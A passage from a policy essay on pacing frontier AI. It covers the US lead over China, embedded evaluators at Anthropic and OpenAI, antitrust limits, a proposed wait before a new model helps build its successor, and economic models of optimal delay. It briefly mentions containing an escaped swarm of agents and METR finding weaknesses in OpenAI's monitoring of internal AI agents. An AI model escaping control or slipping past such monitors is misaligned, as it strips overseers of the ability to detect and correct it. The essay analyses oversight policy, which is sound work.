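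Amodei hopes for an extra year or two of alignment research, but a US lead of six to twelve months allows a year at most, and only if the US is willing to let China catch up. To get more time, the US would need to widen the lead or persuade China to slow down too.

Other evidence fits the lower end of his range. Moonshot said in October that Kimi K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. METR estimated early in the year that companies' internal models were about two months ahead of their public ones. Together these figures suggest that Kimi K3.1 Pro was at least five months behind the best American models, though Chinese companies may also have stronger unreleased models.

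The calculation also depends on China's speed being independent of America's. Chinese developers can learn from American models and try to copy their abilities, so slower American releases might slow China too. Theft of model weights could erase the lead overnight, so Anthropic has good reason to spend part of its delay on security. Amodei wants to widen the lead with tighter export controls, and Mowshowitz lists three bills he supports: Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

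American rivals limit a single company's ability to slow down more than Chinese ones do. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over a domestic competitor, but only about an eighth to a quarter of a lead of six to twelve months over China. Competition with China is therefore a weak objection to a short slowdown that all the leading American companies join, but a much stronger objection to one that lasts years.

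American and Chinese officials have begun to talk, but not about how fast to develop AI. Amodei notes that during a Chinese state visit in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help contain an escaped swarm of agents, but it wouldn't limit what either country builds.

Amodei described several possible agreements with China, which ABC News sets out in order of difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. The next would be to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would be a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He compared this to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side its deterrent, and argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. However, it is much harder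 for inspectors to check what a data centre is being used to train than to count missiles. Berkowitz said in September that nobody in China was having a similar debate about stopping.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are supposed to solve the problem of detection. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and had started discussions with Hugging Face. It wants evaluators to be experts in frontier models and to hold no shares in the company they assess. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions.

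METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, assesses how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Any speed limit would depend on that assessment. The paper discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to reveal where they depended on redacted material.

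Anthropic's reason is plausible, and the problem is a lasting one, because the evidence that best shows how fast a company is moving may also show rivals how to keep up. Evaluators could partly solve this by sharing the full evidence with a government agency, or with evaluators at other companies who must keep it secret. For now, readers have to trust METR's judgement on the question that matters most for pacing.

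A METR exercise in October found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September. He hopes OpenAI will build on this first phase to meet the full commitment.

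Evaluators make racing easier to detect, but they can't impose the penalty that would deter it. They would help most if each company already wanted to slow down and only needed to know that the other was slowing down too.

### Antitrust law and a measure of pace

US antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to competitors who agree to limit what they produce. A pact to delay new models might look like such an agreement. Good intentions may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' argument that competition on price would endanger public safety.

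A company that slows down alone makes no agreement, so this law did not block Anthropic's delay. Competitors also have more freedom to share safety research or develop common tests than to agree on a pace for their work. In his first essay, Amodei wrote that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Congress could pass a narrow exemption or set the same limits for every frontier company. The second option is simpler because the companies would not have to agree on anything among themselves.

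Lawmakers would also need a definition of pace that outsiders can check, because a delay measured against a company's own plans is hard to verify. For example, Anthropic moved its pretraining from November to January, but few outsiders can know whether it would have been ready in November.

OpenAI has published data on the perplexity of its models over time, and Parekh reports that Amodei praised this as a yardstick for capability. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. If p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next, perplexity is e raised to the average of −ln p. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. Regulators could limit how far perplexity may fall in a year.

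Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and changes smoothly, but it depends on which text the testers choose and how the model divides it into tokens. It is also a poor measure of the skills a model gains in later reinforcement learning, which probably include much of what makes agents good at hacking. A workable limit would need to combine perplexity with tests of what models can do.

### A speed limit on AI-run research

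Amodei proposes a compulsory wait before a company uses a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Nolan reports that he suggests perhaps 60 to 90 days for the law, while Anthropic is trying out 14 days. During that time, the company won't use a model that advances the frontier for research on making future models more capable, but it can use the model for safety and security work. The wait would give evaluators a chance to find a fault before it could pass to a successor. Weeks before the proposal, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research enough to meet the company's own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

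Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's offer to wait 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the offer to slowing to 85 when the driver ought to stop. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from the most dangerous capabilities, in which case waiting 14 days for each would add at most 84 days.

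On the same assumption, waits of 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two Amodei wants. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. A law would also have to define "significantly more powerful" carefully, or a company could avoid the wait by making many small improvements. Still, the difference between the two figures fairly reflects how much more Amodei thinks companies could do together than Anthropic can do alone.

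### What is binding

The speed limit is one of five principles Amodei proposes for a US law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The table compares these principles with what Anthropic already does.

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does voluntarily |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | Publishes risk reports |
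| Testing and auditing | Tests by government or licensed outsiders, who could block a release or internal training | Invites outside testers, who can't block a model |
| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like access, modelled on bank supervision | Has hosted METR since October |
| Speed limit | A wait before a much stronger model helps improve the next | Waits 14 days, as an experiment |
| Pacing | Thresholds that stop training or deployment unless safety and security have kept up | Delayed pretraining and paused general releases |

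All five principles are still only a proposal. The power to block internal training would be the biggest change, since no American law now requires a company to get approval before it trains a model. Amodei wants the federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with the federal law. Mowshowitz, often a harsh critic of Anthropic, agrees on both points.

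President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, promising internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Kanchwala, in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes that it creates no binding rules. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Meta signed even though its chief executive opposes a coordinated slowdown, and the promised outside audits could help with detection. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

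The UK's proposed Manchester Compact is at an earlier stage, and no country has signed it yet. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on 30 November that Britain would seek the compact during its 2027 G20 presidency, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Because the G20 includes both the United States and China, the compact could apply to developers that American law cannot reach. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, but the announced subjects do not include a limit on the pace of development.

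## What delay costs and how long a delay is worth

If companies waited 60 to 90 days before using each new model to help build the next, AI development could take at least a year longer. Whether that is worth it depends on what people lose in the meantime and how much safer the extra time makes them. Economists and philosophers have modelled this trade-off, and their answers range from no delay to decades of caution.

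### What people lose by waiting

The largest possible loss from delay is in medicine. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His company sells AI, but he makes this forecast in an essay where he argues for slowing down.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year. A delay adds only the deaths that AI would have prevented, and a year's delay would add far fewer than 62 million because even very capable AI couldn't prevent every death from its first day. Bostrom notes that many new treatments need long clinical trials and then more time to reach most of the world. If a treatment would save 500,000 lives a year once it was in general use, making it available three months later would mean about 125,000 more deaths.

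Estimates of lost income are also forecasts. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, cite a McKinsey forecast that AI and other automation would add between 0.6 and 3.6 percentage points to annual US growth up to 2040. In a $30 trillion economy, losing one year of that extra growth would reduce annual output by between $180 billion and about $1.1 trillion.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) cites several studies in which AI made workers more productive, especially those with less skill or experience. But these gains came from models people already have, and people would keep those models if companies developed new ones more slowly. The clearest measured loss from waiting is in security, where Mozilla fixed 271 Firefox flaws with a model that most defenders could not use.

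### A slower frontier or a later release

Slowing frontier AI development delays every later model and whatever depends on it. Customers may also get less service if companies move computing power to safety research.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, estimates the loss from delay with a model of a company that divides its computing between customers, capability research and safety research. In one plan, the company spends a year on safety research alone, then develops its AI models as it otherwise would have, a year late. Its computing quadruples during that year, so capability research needs only an eighth of the total instead of half. If all the spare computing goes to safety research, customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value of five years' service. Under another plan, which starts with 7.5 months of safety research, they lose 4.1%. These estimates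 come from a model and cover only the services customers receive.

Delaying the release of a finished model usually does less harm than pausing development, because work on its successors can continue. During the delay, the public loses whatever the new model would add to the best one available. If the new model is 10% more useful, a three-month delay loses about 2.5% of the value of a year's use. The loss is greater when the new model can do something no public model can. *Beware delaying public deployment* gives two examples, tools that help people reason and coordinate and AI that speeds up safety research outside the company.

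### The best delay as a formula

Suppose each year of delay costs b in lost benefits, so a delay of T years costs bT. A catastrophe would cost L, and its probability is p if nobody delays. Safety work during the delay lowers that probability to p·e^(−kT), where k measures how fast the risk falls. The expected total cost is

bT + L·p·e^(−kT).

Waiting slightly longer costs b per year and reduces the expected loss from catastrophe by kpL·e^(−kT) per year. It is worth waiting until the two are equal, which happens at

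T = ln(kpL/b)/k.

This holds if kpL is greater than b. Otherwise even the first day of delay loses at least as much as it gains, and the best delay is zero.

For illustration, let p = 0.1, L = 100 and b = 1, so that a catastrophe is as bad as a hundred years of delay. The table shows how the answer depends on k.

| k | Fall in risk per year | Best delay | Risk left after the delay | Expected total cost |
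|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | None | 10% | 10.0 |
| 0.2 | 18% | 3.5 years | 5% | 8.5 |
| 0.5 | 39% | 3.2 years | 2% | 5.2 |
| 1 | 63% | 2.3 years | 1% | 3.3 |
| 2 | 86% | 1.5 years | 0.5% | 2.0 |

The longest delays are worthwhile when safety research progresses at a moderate pace. If progress is slow, waiting achieves too little to outweigh its drawbacks. If it is very fast, the work is soon done and a long delay is unnecessary.

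Doubling p or L, or halving b, adds ln(2)/k years to the best delay. That is 1.4 years when k is 0.5 and 6.9 years when k is 0.1. So if two people both think safety research is slow, a modest disagreement about the danger can lead one to want no delay and the other to want a seven-year delay.

Nobody has measured k, but Gan infers a value from the AI Futures Project's estimates that the chance of catastrophe is 75% at full speed and about 40% under strict safety requirements. Gan treats those requirements as a 12-month pause and calculates that each month of safety research would have to remove 8.3% of the later danger, which makes k slightly more than 1. This only converts one group's judgement into a rate. It is also clearer that the short pauses of 2026 improved monitoring than that they improved alignment.

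The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). With its 75% risk and the same L and b, the formula gives a delay of about 4 years if k is 1 and 13.5 years if k is 0.2. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, told Semafor that people who want the growth and abundance AI could bring need to avoid its risks first. The formula can account for this with a larger L, since a catastrophe would also destroy all the later benefits.

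### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that a delay makes the world safer. If a rival carries on, a company that waits may suffer the losses from delay while barely reducing the danger. AI might also help to prevent pandemics or wars, in which case each year of waiting would mean losing that protection as well as income and medicine.

Slowing down without extra safety research could leave people worse off. Gan separates the risk of operating a model, which builds up every month, from the risk of taking the next step in capability. A slower pace adds months of the first risk and doesn't reduce the second.

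The formula also fixes the length of the delay in advance. In practice, a company can wait, learn more and then decide, but it can't undo a catastrophe, so waiting is more valuable when useful information is on its way. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that regulators first choose between immediate release and a trial in a controlled setting, then use the results of any trial to decide whether to release or withdraw the system. Similarly, in Bostrom's simulations of repeated safety tests, the best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing.

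A pause may end sooner than its designers intended, but Bostrom warns that it could also become a permanent ban or push work into military programmes. If a pause came too early and seemed pointless, people might refuse to pause again when it mattered.

Finally, b is an average over people with very different interests. A seriously ill 80-year-old may lose any chance of a cure during a five-year delay, while a healthy 20-year-old can probably wait.

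### Slow adoption while harms come to light

Acemoglu and Lensman, two economists at MIT, ask how quickly an economy should adopt a powerful technology that might be harmful. In their model, the technology improves faster than the one it replaces, but it may cause a disaster. If it does, some of the industries that have adopted it can't switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none will come.

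In one numerical example, the initial chance that the technology is disastrous is 20%, and if it is, the disaster would take 20 years to appear on average. Twenty years without a disaster would reduce that chance to about 8%. The best plan introduces the technology in the least dangerous industries first. It takes about 40 years to reach all industries if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points.

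In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly. One reason is that the model assumes damage is proportional to the technology's power, so faster improvement also means a worse disaster. Another is that faster growth makes the distant future count for more, so a short delay matters less by comparison. In the version published in 2024, Acemoglu and Lensman limit this result to cases where the damage is large. They also find that companies left to themselves generally adopt too fast, because they bear only part of the damage.

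Gans objects that people in this model learn about harms just by waiting, however little they use the technology. If harms appear only in use, slow adoption also slows learning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that using AI brings a benefit of 1 per period, with a 30% chance that it also does damage of 4 per period. The expected result of the first period is a loss of 0.2. But if people can then stop using a harmful system, they have a 70% chance of gaining 1 in the second period. With the future discounted by 10%, that is worth 0.63, which outweighs the first loss and makes the system worth trying. If they can't stop, the second period brings another expected loss, and they should not have adopted it so widely.

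This objection is strong for harms that are visible and reversible, such as poor results from AI in schools. It is weaker for the dangers that worry Amodei most, which may be impossible to reverse and can show up before release, as they did in OpenAI's tests in July. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that the technology keeps improving whether or not anyone uses it, so their model is of little help in deciding whether to slow frontier development. Their result mainly supports gradual release and use.

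### Growth against the risk of extinction

Jones (2023), a Stanford economist, asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* how long society should keep using AI if it raises economic growth to 10% a year but each year of use carries a 1% chance of killing everyone.

In Jones's model, how long society should use AI depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. Suppose AI carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to people's wellbeing, society should use AI for 40 years, which would raise income 55-fold but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. Under another common assumption, in which extra income loses value faster and wellbeing has an upper limit, society should stop after 4.5 years, with a 4% chance of extinction. If the annual risk is 2%, society should not use AI at all under either assumption. Jones says these risk figures are made up.

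A second version assumes a single risk of extinction at the start. With the upper limit on wellbeing, society should accept a risk of no more than 4.9% in return for 10% growth. Even infinite income would raise the acceptable risk only to 7.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk for 10% growth rises to 29%, because longer lives keep their value better than extra money does.

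The model's main weakness, which Jones acknowledges, is that it doesn't let society wait for AI to become safer. Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, extended the model to include pauses. In 2025 Houlden corrected an error in the code and reported that pausing was the best choice in some cases. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people would think extinction worse, because it also prevents future generations from existing.

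### Bostrom's case for a short pause

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to about 1,400 years by ending ageing. Launching it immediately would then increase average life expectancy if the chance of killing everyone were below about 97%. If success raised the average to only 60 years, the chance would have to be below 33%.

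He then lets the risk fall over time and gets a formula for the best delay very similar to the one above. In his version, a catastrophe is roughly as bad as 41 years of delay, because most of the people it killed would have died within a few decades anyway. If the initial risk is 20% and safety work halves it every year, the best delay is 2.6 years. If the risk falls by only 10% a year, the best delay is about eight months.

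*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* shows that the second answer is sensitive to its assumptions. If future years of life are discounted by 3% a year, the best delay rises from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best delay drops to zero. With some aversion to gambling on very long lives as well, it is 1.1 years.

Bostrom expects the most useful safety work to happen once the finished system exists and researchers can study it. He therefore suggests moving quickly to that point and then pausing, often for months or a few years, before full deployment. This seems to conflict with the warning in *Beware delaying public deployment* against holding back finished models, but the two can be compatible if the company also stops using the system to build a stronger one.

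Häggström, who also criticizes Anthropic's 14-day wait, argues in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom's paper ignores future generations and misjudges what living people want. He thinks most people would refuse a thousand years of life if it came with even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster. He also wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. His point about consent is good, but it doesn't settle how long to wait, because a delay also affects sick people who never agreed to it.

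Much of the gap between Jones's and Bostrom's estimates of acceptable risk comes from how much they assume medicine will lengthen lives. When Jones adds longer lives, the acceptable risk rises from about 5% to 29%. When Bostrom assumes only a modest extension of life, it falls from 97% to 33%. Acemoglu and Lensman consider smaller disasters and leave out longer lives, so their decades of gradual adoption can't be compared directly with Bostrom's few years of delay.

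### Whose lives count

Bostrom's calculation leaves out people not yet born. Including them could make L enormous, because extinction would prevent all future lives, while a year's delay would shorten a long future only slightly. Raising L from 100 to 10,000 in the simple formula lengthens the best delay from 3.2 to 12.4 years when k is 0.5, and from zero to 46 years when k is 0.1. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, counting future people, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

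Counting future people doesn't always favour caution. Jones finds that if AI lengthens lives, giving more weight to the future can raise the acceptable risk above 90%, because later generations live longer too. But Jones is comparing using AI now with never using it. If waiting would bring the same longer lives at a lower risk, future people would have good reason to prefer waiting.

Waiting also has dangers, such as nuclear war. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed such dangers against those of AI and was surprised by how easily a few percent risk from AI could be a reasonable gamble for humanity. People concerned only with their own survival should accept an even higher risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that if people discount the future, quick gains can outweigh even certain extinction later. Many readers will take that as a reason to doubt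 such heavy discounting.

In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, one critic said the paper's calculation had almost no relevance to policy and feared that people would cite it in favour of acceleration anyway. A reply defended the focus on living people as one part of a fuller moral view. That defence is reasonable because governments owe something to patients who are alive now, but it would be a mistake to treat that obligation as the whole answer.

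Both views can support a short delay. If safety work halves a 20% risk every year, even Bostrom's narrow calculation supports waiting more than two years. The views differ when safety progress is slow, because then only great concern for future people can justify waiting for decades.

### The estimates that would change the answer most

The most useful number to know would be k, the rate at which safety work reduces risk, because raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 changes the answer in the simple example from no delay to a delay of more than three years. Testing whether the safety gains from a delay carry over to the next, stronger model would be a better guide than working backwards from one group's opinions, although it would not measure the chance of catastrophe itself.

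Estimates of the initial risk also vary. Gan compares estimates of 75% from the AI Futures Project, 25% from the forecasting group Samotsvety, and medians of 5 to 10% from surveys of AI researchers. These figures don't all refer to the same event or period. With k at 0.5 and the other numbers unchanged, an initial risk of 5% would justify a delay of 1.8 years, and 75% would justify 7.2 years.

Gans's case for faster adoption is strong only if testers miss most serious harms before release, so it would also help to know what share they find.

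The most important unknown about the harm from delay is how much sooner faster AI would bring treatments to patients. If researchers are waiting for discoveries that only stronger models can make, a year's delay in frontier AI could make patients wait a full year longer. If clinical trials are the bottleneck, the added wait would be much shorter for many patients, and governments could help them more by speeding up trials than by speeding up AI.
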